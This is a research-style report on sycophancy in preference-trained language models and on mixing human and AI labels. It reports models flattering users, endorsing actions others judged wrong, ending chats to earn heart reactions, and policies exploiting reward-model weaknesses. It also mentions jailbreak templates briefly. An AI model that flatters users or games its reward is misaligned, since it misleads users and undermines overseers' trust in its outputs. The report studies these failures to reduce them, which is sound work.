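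Excessive agreement can begin before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks it through the training of SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model. In one test, the model replied to posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. It validated the writer in 5% of its replies before it learned to imitate example replies, in 62% afterwards, and in 52% after preference training. In this model, the example replies caused the excessive agreement, and preference training slightly reduced it. Developers should therefore check example replies for flattery as carefully as they check preference labels.

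### Heart reactions as a reward

Meta has tested user approval as a reward on a much larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people left on replies from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart.

They added this prediction to two existing rewards, for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3), and trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Real users then tried the versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

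| | No heart reward | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the heart reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The estimate of the smaller gain is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both versions. The helpfulness and safety scores came from reward models, so they don't directly measure how much worse people would have found the replies.

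The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Average length changed by no more than 2%, so longer replies do not explain the extra hearts. The extra hearts came mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts had also been most common in the training data.

The policy also learned to end conversations. People often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The heavily weighted version wrote lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes said goodbye several turns in a row. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

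One of the paper's examples shows how such a reward can favour dismissiveness. A user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply offers to listen and asks what is on the user's mind. A higher-scoring reply drops that question, adds that "tough times are temporary" and lists places to get help. A rater using the form above could reasonably mark that remark as minimising the user's feelings. A heart doesn't show whether a reply was kind or cheerfully dismissive, and the 99.9% of messages without one include both good and hurtful replies.

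The heart reward also sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this had little effect, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had a similar problem with a public update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

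In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The other changes included better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes, so the ratings are a likely but unproven contributor.

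The checks before release also missed the problem. Automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. User approval had become part of the reward and was also the main argument for release, so the trial could not reveal a fault that users liked. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

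### Why users reward flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already linked flattery to preference labels in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024). They studied assistants trained on human feedback and warned that this feedback can favour replies that match the user's beliefs over true ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia later showed, in the proof described above, how training strengthens this kind of bias.

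Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, extended the study of sycophancy from facts to personal advice. They gave 11 models thousands of requests and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average in 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

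The study's best-known figure is that AI models affirm users' actions "49% more often" than humans do. The 49 is a difference in percentage points, and may be an average over the study's three sets of prompts, where the differences were 48, 51 and 47 points. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed users' actions 39% of the time and the models averaged about 87%, more than twice the human rate. A 49% increase would have put the models at only 58%. A chart in the study, which The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes, confirms this reading, since it shows individual models 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

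These rates cover only replies with an explicit verdict. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the same name that their AI judge could not reliably separate implicit approval from neutrality. For the typical model, 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests had an explicit verdict. The pattern held when they counted the other replies in different ways, but the 87% endorsement rate does not apply to all conversations about advice.

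To measure the effect on people, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the model 8–9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

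The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery. Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Participants may have disliked being condemned more than they enjoyed being praised, and the study had no neutral condition. Still, if users choose between such replies in a product, their labels will favour the reply that endorses their actions.

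In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each verdict in both a warm, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from endorsing the user's actions, so a developer may be able to keep the friendly wording and change only the verdict. But the fine-tuning experiments suggest that training for friendly wording can change the verdict too.

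### Remedies and their evidence

Even if tone and correctness are scored separately, the two scores have to be combined into one reward. Suppose the reward is correctness plus w times friendliness, each rated from 1 to 5. In the sales example above, the warm but wrong reply B scores 1 for correctness and 5 for friendliness, and the curt but correct reply C scores 5 and 2. B gets the higher reward if 1 + 5w is greater than 5 + 2w, which happens when w is above 1.33. If B had only left out a caveat and scored 4 for correctness, it would get the higher reward with any w above 0.33. A weight low enough to keep obvious falsehoods from being rewarded over correct replies can therefore still let warmth make up for small errors, which are harder to notice.

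In Meta's results, a lower weight on hearts reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them. The moderate version, with a third of the heavy version's weight on hearts, had about a third of the gain in hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. The researchers saw no repeated goodbyes, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled.

A stricter approach is to count warmth only when a reply is good enough in other respects. Han and colleagues propose counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which they expect would stop unnecessary goodbyes, but they have not tested it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but have not tested this either. Both methods need a reliable way to check correctness, which is easier for a percentage than for advice about a family quarrel.

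The choice of preference pairs also matters. If every pair contrasts a warm, correct reply with a curt, correct one, the reward model learns to favor warmth but learns nothing about correctness. It may then score reply B, which is warm but wrong, as highly as reply A, which is warm and correct. Developers therefore also need pairs like A and B, which differ only in correctness. Some of these pairs should involve upset users, because the warm models did worst with such users.

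Models could also learn the same lesson by imitating examples of warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest collecting such examples from skilled therapists, but nobody has yet reported a test. The nearest evidence comes from Shi and colleagues, who trained a version on their smaller set with the tone matched to the task. Replies were warm for emotional support, direct for mathematics and firm for prompts that invite flattery. The share of answers that didn't agree with the user rose from 3.7% to 9.6% for Llama, from 6.4% to 7.9% for Qwen and from 4.3% to 5.6% for DeepSeek. Honesty rose by 20 points for Qwen but fell by 8 for Llama and 6 for DeepSeek. Matching tone to task seems safer than being warm everywhere, but all three models still agreed with the user more than 90% of the time.

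A system prompt can reduce sycophancy without retraining, but it can also make a model withhold validation that the user deserves. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic, but seven of them withheld deserved validation in at most 5.5% of the relevant conversations. A prompt to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models. It also made seven of them withhold deserved validation significantly more often, and about half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two of four models.

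Whatever the remedy, the developer should compare the model before and after training on questions that real users might ask while upset or mistaken. The developer should ask each question alone, with a sad remark, with a false belief, and with both. If the original model is wrong 20% of the time, testing each version of the model on about 570 questions gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 27%. Fewer questions are usually enough when both versions answer the same ones. The test should also include users who are right and deserve support, because otherwise a model could pass by contradicting everyone.

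## Combining human and AI labels

A developer who knows where an AI judge makes mistakes can still use it. People can label the pairs that the judge handles badly, or they can label a random sample that the developer uses to correct the judge's other labels.

### What developers report using

NVIDIA describes in detail the mix of preference data it used to train a reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model. The mix included HelpSteer3, a commercially usable subset of LMArena's votes, and safety pairs that needed no annotators. For harmful prompts, NVIDIA paired a safe reply with a harmful one. It got the harmful replies by using jailbreak templates (wording that gets round a model's safety training) or by keeping outputs that a safety classifier had flagged. For harmless prompts, it paired an ordinary answer with a needless refusal. Pairs like these could help offset the leniency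 towards refusals that Pasch found in AI judges.

The reward model writes out its reasoning and scores each reply from 1 to 5. It then rates the pair from 1 (the first reply is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty equal to the total distance between its three numbers and the labels. If it answered 4, 2 and 2 where the labels were 3, 2 and 3, the penalty was 2.

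The policy then wrote 16 replies to each prompt. To score them, the reward model compared each reply with the next, and the last with the first, which took 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. NVIDIA calls this RLHF, although a model made all these comparisons. Most of the human influence came through the labels that had trained the reward model.

NVIDIA's later reports give less detail about who labelled the data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists HelpSteer3, LMArena votes and newer human preference data, and adds written principles to guide the reward model on topics such as safety. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies are more likely to exploit weaknesses in a reward model. NVIDIA therefore trained a larger reward model on more data, but the report doesn't break the data down by source. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) mentions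 "newly collected preference data" without saying who labelled it.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) took a different approach with its open model Olmo 3, combining pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs that simply assume a stronger model's reply is better than a weaker one's (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *GAW-PO* (2026) later filtered the set and kept 209,000 pairs, or 80%, which implies a full set of about 260,000. The two kinds of pair improved different skills, so using both worked better than using either alone. But before filtering, both kinds favoured long replies, so combining them didn't remove that bias. The chosen reply was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the others.

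It is harder to find out which labels the leading closed models use. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that their developers treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and that industry practice is more opaque than the research literature. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI for its Claude models, so some of its labels come from a model. OpenAI has described using user ratings and clinician reviews. These facts don't show what proportion of either company's labels comes from humans.

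The final training recipes of several leading Chinese models make it hard to infer how much the models rely on human labels. Lambert lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among models trained to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. If the teacher was trained on human labels, the new model can learn those preferences without any new labels.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. This understates the bias in human labels, but it explains why a mix is attractive. Extra labels average out noise but not bias, so a small number of human labels may be more useful for checking the AI judge than as additional training data. Lee and colleagues gained nothing from pooling the two kinds of label, possibly because pooling doesn't use this difference.

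### Choosing which pairs people label

Routing means deciding, pair by pair, whether a person or a model supplies the label. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a router using MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs that each have both human and AI labels. Crowd workers on Prolific supplied the human labels and GPT-4 the AI ones. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post for Ai2, explains the procedure, which has four steps:

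1. Make many versions of the dataset. In each, a different selection of pairs gets the human label and the rest get GPT-4's.
2. Train a reward model on each version and measure its accuracy on RewardBench.
3. Fit a quadratic regression that predicts this accuracy from the number of human-labelled pairs with certain characteristics, such as a long prompt or two similar replies.
4. Use the regression to predict the accuracy of many new mixes without training on them, and choose the best.

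The regression predicts the value of a whole dataset, so the developer estimates what a human label adds for one kind of pair by checking how much the prediction changes when a person labels one more pair of that kind. Suppose, for illustration, that the predicted accuracy is 70 + 4h − 0.5h², where h is the number of complex prompts sent to people, in thousands. The first thousand adds 3.5 points and the fourth adds only 0.5, while a fifth would lower accuracy by 0.5. More human labels can make a dataset worse if crowd workers make more mistakes than GPT-4 on the additional pairs.

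Miranda and colleagues report that reward models trained on the chosen mix did 7–13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. On MultiPref, a mix with about 37% human labels beat all-human labels. If a human label costs $1 and an AI label one cent, labelling 10,000 pairs this way costs about $3,760 instead of $10,000.

The RewardBench gain probably overstates the benefit, because the router learned to choose mixes that score well on that test. On other benchmarks, where the reward model had to pick the best of several replies, the mix did only 2–3% better. The cost comparison also leaves out the paired labels and the many reward models needed to build the router. A developer can spread that cost over later projects, since the router also worked on preference datasets it hadn't seen. But GPT-4 is now an old judge, and a newer one might need human labels on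 different pairs.

Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI. A request to rename a file can therefore go to the AI judge. An email that has to raise a complaint, avoid a conflict and stay under 100 words is a better use of a crowd worker's time. A question about interactions between several medicines needs an expert, and this experiment didn't include any.

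RewardBench is also poorly suited to training a router for tone. Training on it gives a router no signal to send a human annotator a pair of equally correct replies when one is dismissive. A developer who cares about tone would need to replace RewardBench in step 2 with a test set that experts have labelled for tone.

### How much one label is worth

Liu and colleagues describe a more general way to choose pairs, which treats labelling as the design of an experiment. The value of a label depends on how uncertain its outcome is and how reliable the annotator is. They write the probability that an annotator chooses A as σ(k · gap), where the gap is the difference between the two replies' scores and k is the annotator's reliability. One label then provides this much information about the gap:

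information = k² · p · (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that this annotator picks A. When k = 1, a label on an evenly split pair provides 0.25 units, while a label on a pair where 95% would choose A provides 0.0475, about a fifth as much. The judge's soft labels can help find the evenly split pairs. Nearly identical replies are an exception, since a label on them provides little information about what readers value.

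The formula can also help decide whom to pay. For a gap of 1.39, an annotator with k = 1 chooses A 80% of the time and provides 0.16 units per label. A less careful annotator with k = 0.5 chooses A 67% of the time and provides 0.056 units, so one label from the first annotator is worth about three from the second. If the first annotator charges five times as much per label, the second is better value.

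This comparison assumes that the careless annotator makes random mistakes, not consistent ones such as reading "we all make mistakes" as sympathy. Many of the methods that Liu and colleagues review also assume that an annotator is equally reliable on every topic, which is unlikely for judgments of tone.

### Correcting the judge with a shared sample

Routing leaves the judge's bias in every pair that no person labels. A correction can reduce that bias if people label a random sample of the pairs the judge labeled.

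Suppose an AI judge prefers the warmer reply in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On a random 500 that people also label, the judge prefers the warmer reply 68% of the time and people do so 55% of the time. The judge's figure is 13 points too high, so the corrected share is

70% − (68% − 55%) = 57%

The precision of this estimate depends on how often the judge and people disagree about individual pairs. Suppose they disagree on 25% of the sample: in 19% only the judge prefers the warmer reply, and in 6% only people do. The variance of the difference between their labels is 0.25 − 0.13² = 0.233. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling, is

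√( 0.233/500 + 0.70 × 0.30/10,000 ) = 0.022

If the developer used only the 500 human labels, the estimate would be 55% with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/500), which is also 0.022, so the 10,000 AI labels add almost no precision. The judge's uncorrected estimate of 70% has a standard error of just 0.005, so it looks much more precise than the other two estimates even though it is much too high.

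A more accurate judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 10% of pairs: 8% where only the judge prefers the warmer reply and 2% where only people do. It prefers the warmer reply in 63% of all pairs and 61% of the sample, so the corrected share is again 57%. But the standard error falls to about 0.015, which would take about 1,150 human labels without the judge. Correction removes the judge's average bias in both cases, but it saves human labour only when the judge already agrees closely with people.

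The break-even point is about 25% disagreement because a yes-or-no label has a variance of at most 0.25. Above that rate, the differences between the judge's labels and the human labels vary more than the human labels do.

Applying only part of the correction can make a poor judge somewhat useful. The corrected share also equals the human share in the sample plus the judge's overall share minus its share in the sample, or 55% + (70% − 68%). For the judge with 25% disagreement, it is best to multiply the difference in parentheses by about a half. The estimate is then 56% with a standard error of 0.019, which is as precise as using about 650 human labels.

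Disagreement among people limits how far even an ideal AI judge can reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose 80% of readers prefer the same reply in every pair, and the warmer reply is the favourite in half the pairs. A judge that predicted the exact split for each pair still couldn't predict which readers would be in the minority. The remaining variance would be 0.16, compared with 0.25 for human labels alone, so the judge could reduce the number of human labels by at most 36%. If 95% of readers agreed, it could reduce the number by up to 81%. Developers can therefore expect a smaller reduction for tone than for questions with a clear answer.

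### Correcting the training loss

A corrected average doesn't show which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, and training needs a label for each pair. Xia and colleagues deal with this by applying the same subtraction to the DPO loss:

corrected loss = (1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ w · [ ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label) ]

ℓ is the DPO loss for one pair. The first sum covers the N pairs with AI labels, and the second covers the n pairs with both kinds. The weight w is 1 if the replies in both sets come from the same model.

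When the judge and the person agree, the bracket is zero and the pair adds nothing to the correction. If the judge chose A and the person chose B, the bracket simplifies to −m, where m is how much higher the current policy implicitly scores A than B. Subtracting the bracket adds w · m/n to the loss, so training reduces m. If A is usually the warmer reply in these disagreements, the policy learns to favour warmth less in general, including on pairs that no person has checked.

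The usual DPO loss flattens out once a pair is in the right order, but the term this formula adds keeps falling as m becomes more negative, so a large policy could memorise the disputed pairs and push their scores apart without limit. The theory of Xia and colleagues avoids this by assuming that scores are bounded. A developer should watch the loss on held-out pairs and stop training if it starts to rise.

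The weight w matters when one model wrote the replies that people labelled and another wrote the replies that the judge labelled. It is the probability of a pair of replies under the model whose replies the judge labelled, divided by the pair's probability under the model whose replies people labelled. This ratio can become extreme for long replies. If every token is 1% more likely under the first of these models, a 300-token reply is 20 times as likely, and a pair of such replies gets a weight of almost 400. A few pairs could then dominate the correction. Having people label replies from the current policy is safer because it keeps w at 1.

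Xia and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained policy's average reward can fall below that of the best possible policy. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

(1/(β · ε)) · [ √(v/N) + √(v · ν/n) + √ν · (error in w) ]

where v measures how flexible the policy is, ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and ε is a lower limit on the probabilities and weights involved. More AI labels reduce only the term with N. Once that term is small, the developer can make progress only by collecting more human labels or finding a better judge. Lowering ν from 20% to 10% reduces the middle term as much as doubling the human sample does.

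The bound is useful for these comparisons but not for predicting actual performance. A language model gives any particular long reply a tiny probability, which makes ε very small and the bound very large. The bound also omits the constants that determine when correction beats human labels alone, so it can't be used to find the break-even point at 25% disagreement.

### How well the correction works in tests

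In their best-known comparison, Xia and colleagues trained a small model to continue film reviews in a positive tone. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels they treated as human. To imitate a poor AI judge, they flipped 40% of these labels at random, then restored the original label on a fifth of the pairs. They compared the corrected loss with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on all the original labels. They ran similar tests on summaries and dialogue, where the original labels came from people, and one test in which a weak model judged the pairs.

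| Task | True labels from | Errors in the AI labels | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 40% random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | 40% random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | People | 40% random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Qwen3 30B | Mistakes of Qwen3 1.7B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

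The figures are win rates. For film reviews, they are measured against the starting model, and for the other tasks, against replies from the dataset. For summaries and dialogue, AI judges picked the winners, and the figures come from the less random of two sampling settings.

The first three rows of the table provide little evidence about systematic bias, because random flips don't favour long, polished or flattering replies. Such flips mostly shrink the gap between good and bad replies, as in the earlier example of haste and misclicks, and the correction restores it. A developer might recover some of the loss more simply by lowering β. Xia and colleagues used default settings throughout, so their results don't show how much this would help.

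The weak judge is a more realistic test than random flips because its mistakes presumably follow patterns. It agreed with the larger model on only 62% of pairs. The correction closed about 60% of the distance between mixed and true labels, compared with 77–92% for random flips. This is still a worthwhile gain, but both labellers belonged to the Qwen3 family, so the test can't show whether the correction works for a bias that separates models from people.

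These comparisons also leave out a policy trained only on the fifth of pairs with true labels. The judge's 40% disagreement rate in the random-flip tests is well past the break-even point in the warmth example, so the true labels alone might have done as well as the correction, in which case the AI labels contributed nothing.

Xia and colleagues' second method estimates how often people would prefer the policy's replies to the starting model's, without relying on the Bradley–Terry model. They tested it on summaries with two models that agreed on 78% of pairs, one acting as the judge and the other standing in for people. The win rate was 77.6% with uncorrected labels, 79.0% with the correction, 82.4% when the "human" labels also received extra weight, and 84.3% with all true labels. Most of the improvement came from the extra weight. This fits the earlier finding that a partial correction,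 which relies more on human labels, works better with a mediocre judge.

The correction also treats the human labels as correct. If crowd workers reward flattery in the shared sample, the correction will make the policy more flattering. Choosing the right people therefore matters more for that sample than for any other part of the data.

### Planning a labelling budget

A program can label some pairs without people or an AI judge. For an experiment with Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA made about 50,000 preference pairs from 2,000 mathematics and science problems, and labelled them by whether the answer was correct and whether the model had tried to use a tool it didn't have. After a short DPO run, attempts to use unavailable tools fell from 8.3% to 0.7% on a difficult science test. About 10,000 pairs worked nearly as well. Developers should first separate out the pairs that a program can check, then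 divide the rest between people and an AI judge.

For the rest, a pilot in which people and the judge label the same pairs, about 200 chosen at random from each main type of request, shows whether the judge is good enough. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, which is sufficient for a first decision. If they disagree on around 10% or less, correction will save labour. If they disagree on more than about 25%, the developer should find a better judge or rely on human labels for that type of request.

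A more precise correction requires a larger shared sample. The table shows how many pairs people must label to estimate a proportion, such as how often the warmer reply wins, to within a given margin. It assumes 10,000 AI labels and the full correction.

| | Within 5 points | Within 3 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 380 | 1,070 | 2,400 |
| With a judge that disagrees on 20% of pairs | 320 | 940 | 2,410 |
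| With a judge that disagrees on 10% | 160 | 470 | 1,200 |
| With a judge that disagrees on 5% | 80 | 240 | 600 |

Strong AI judges disagree with people on roughly 15–20% of open-ended questions where people have a clear preference, so adding AI labels will often save little human labeling. The numbers apply to each type of request separately, so rare types need their own samples.

For a fixed number of labels, collecting one human label on each of 3,000 pairs is better than collecting three on each of 1,000. Repeated labels show how much people disagree, but they add less information about the judge's average bias than labels on new pairs do. A few hundred pairs with several labels each are enough to measure the disagreement.

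A developer who cares about the tone of a general assistant could spend $30,000 to label 100,000 pairs as follows. The AI label price is Lambert's upper figure, and the human prices are assumptions within his range.

| Who labels | Which pairs | Labels | Price per label | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | All 100,000, in both orders | 200,000 | $0.01 | $2,000 |
| Crowd workers | 3,000 chosen at random | 3,000 | $2 | $6,000 |
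| Crowd workers | 4,000 that are moderately complex or sensitive, or where the order changed the judge's verdict | 4,000 | $2 | $8,000 |
| Experts | 1,400 from users in distress | 1,400 | $10 | $14,000 |
| Users | Pairs shown to the person who wrote the prompt | As many as they provide | $0 | $0 |

Paying crowd workers to label everything once would cost $200,000. But $30,000 is far too little for even a small vendor contract, so the developer would probably have to recruit crowd workers through a platform and hire experts directly.

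Nearly half of the budget pays experts to label just over 1% of the pairs, because mistakes on these pairs matter most and the judge is least reliable on them. Correcting the judge's labels on these pairs would save little expert time. About 1,000 of the expert pairs should be a random sample of messages from distressed users. The other 400 can be pairs with responses that look dismissive, since a random sample may contain very few.

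If the judge and the crowd disagree on 20% of pairs, the random crowd sample measures the judge's overall bias to within about 1.6 points. For a type of request that makes up a tenth of the data, the margin is about 5 points. The developer should keep 500 of the sampled pairs out of training to test the correction, because the pairs used to make the correction can't test it independently.

The developer must exclude the 4,000 routed pairs from the correction, or at least weight them differently, because they are harder than average and would make the judge look worse than it is. If the developer chose them with known probabilities, it can weight each pair by one divided by its probability of selection. A pair with a one-in-two chance would count twice, and one with a one-in-fifty chance would count 50 times. In training, the human label replaces the judge's for these pairs.

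Users' labels are free, but users tend to favour replies that agree with them. Their labels are therefore best kept for questions that only the recipient can answer, such as which of two equally correct replies felt kinder.

The developer shouldn't spend the whole budget on the first round of training, because the policy's replies change as it trains and a correction measured on the old ones may no longer apply. Splitting the 3,000 random pairs into three batches of 1,000 lets the developer measure the judge's bias again after each round. For a small team that can't yet afford any of this, Lambert recommends starting with AI feedback and expects human labels to become necessary as the work grows. Even for such a team, the 200-pair pilot is worth doing first, and at $2 a label it costs $400 for each type of request.
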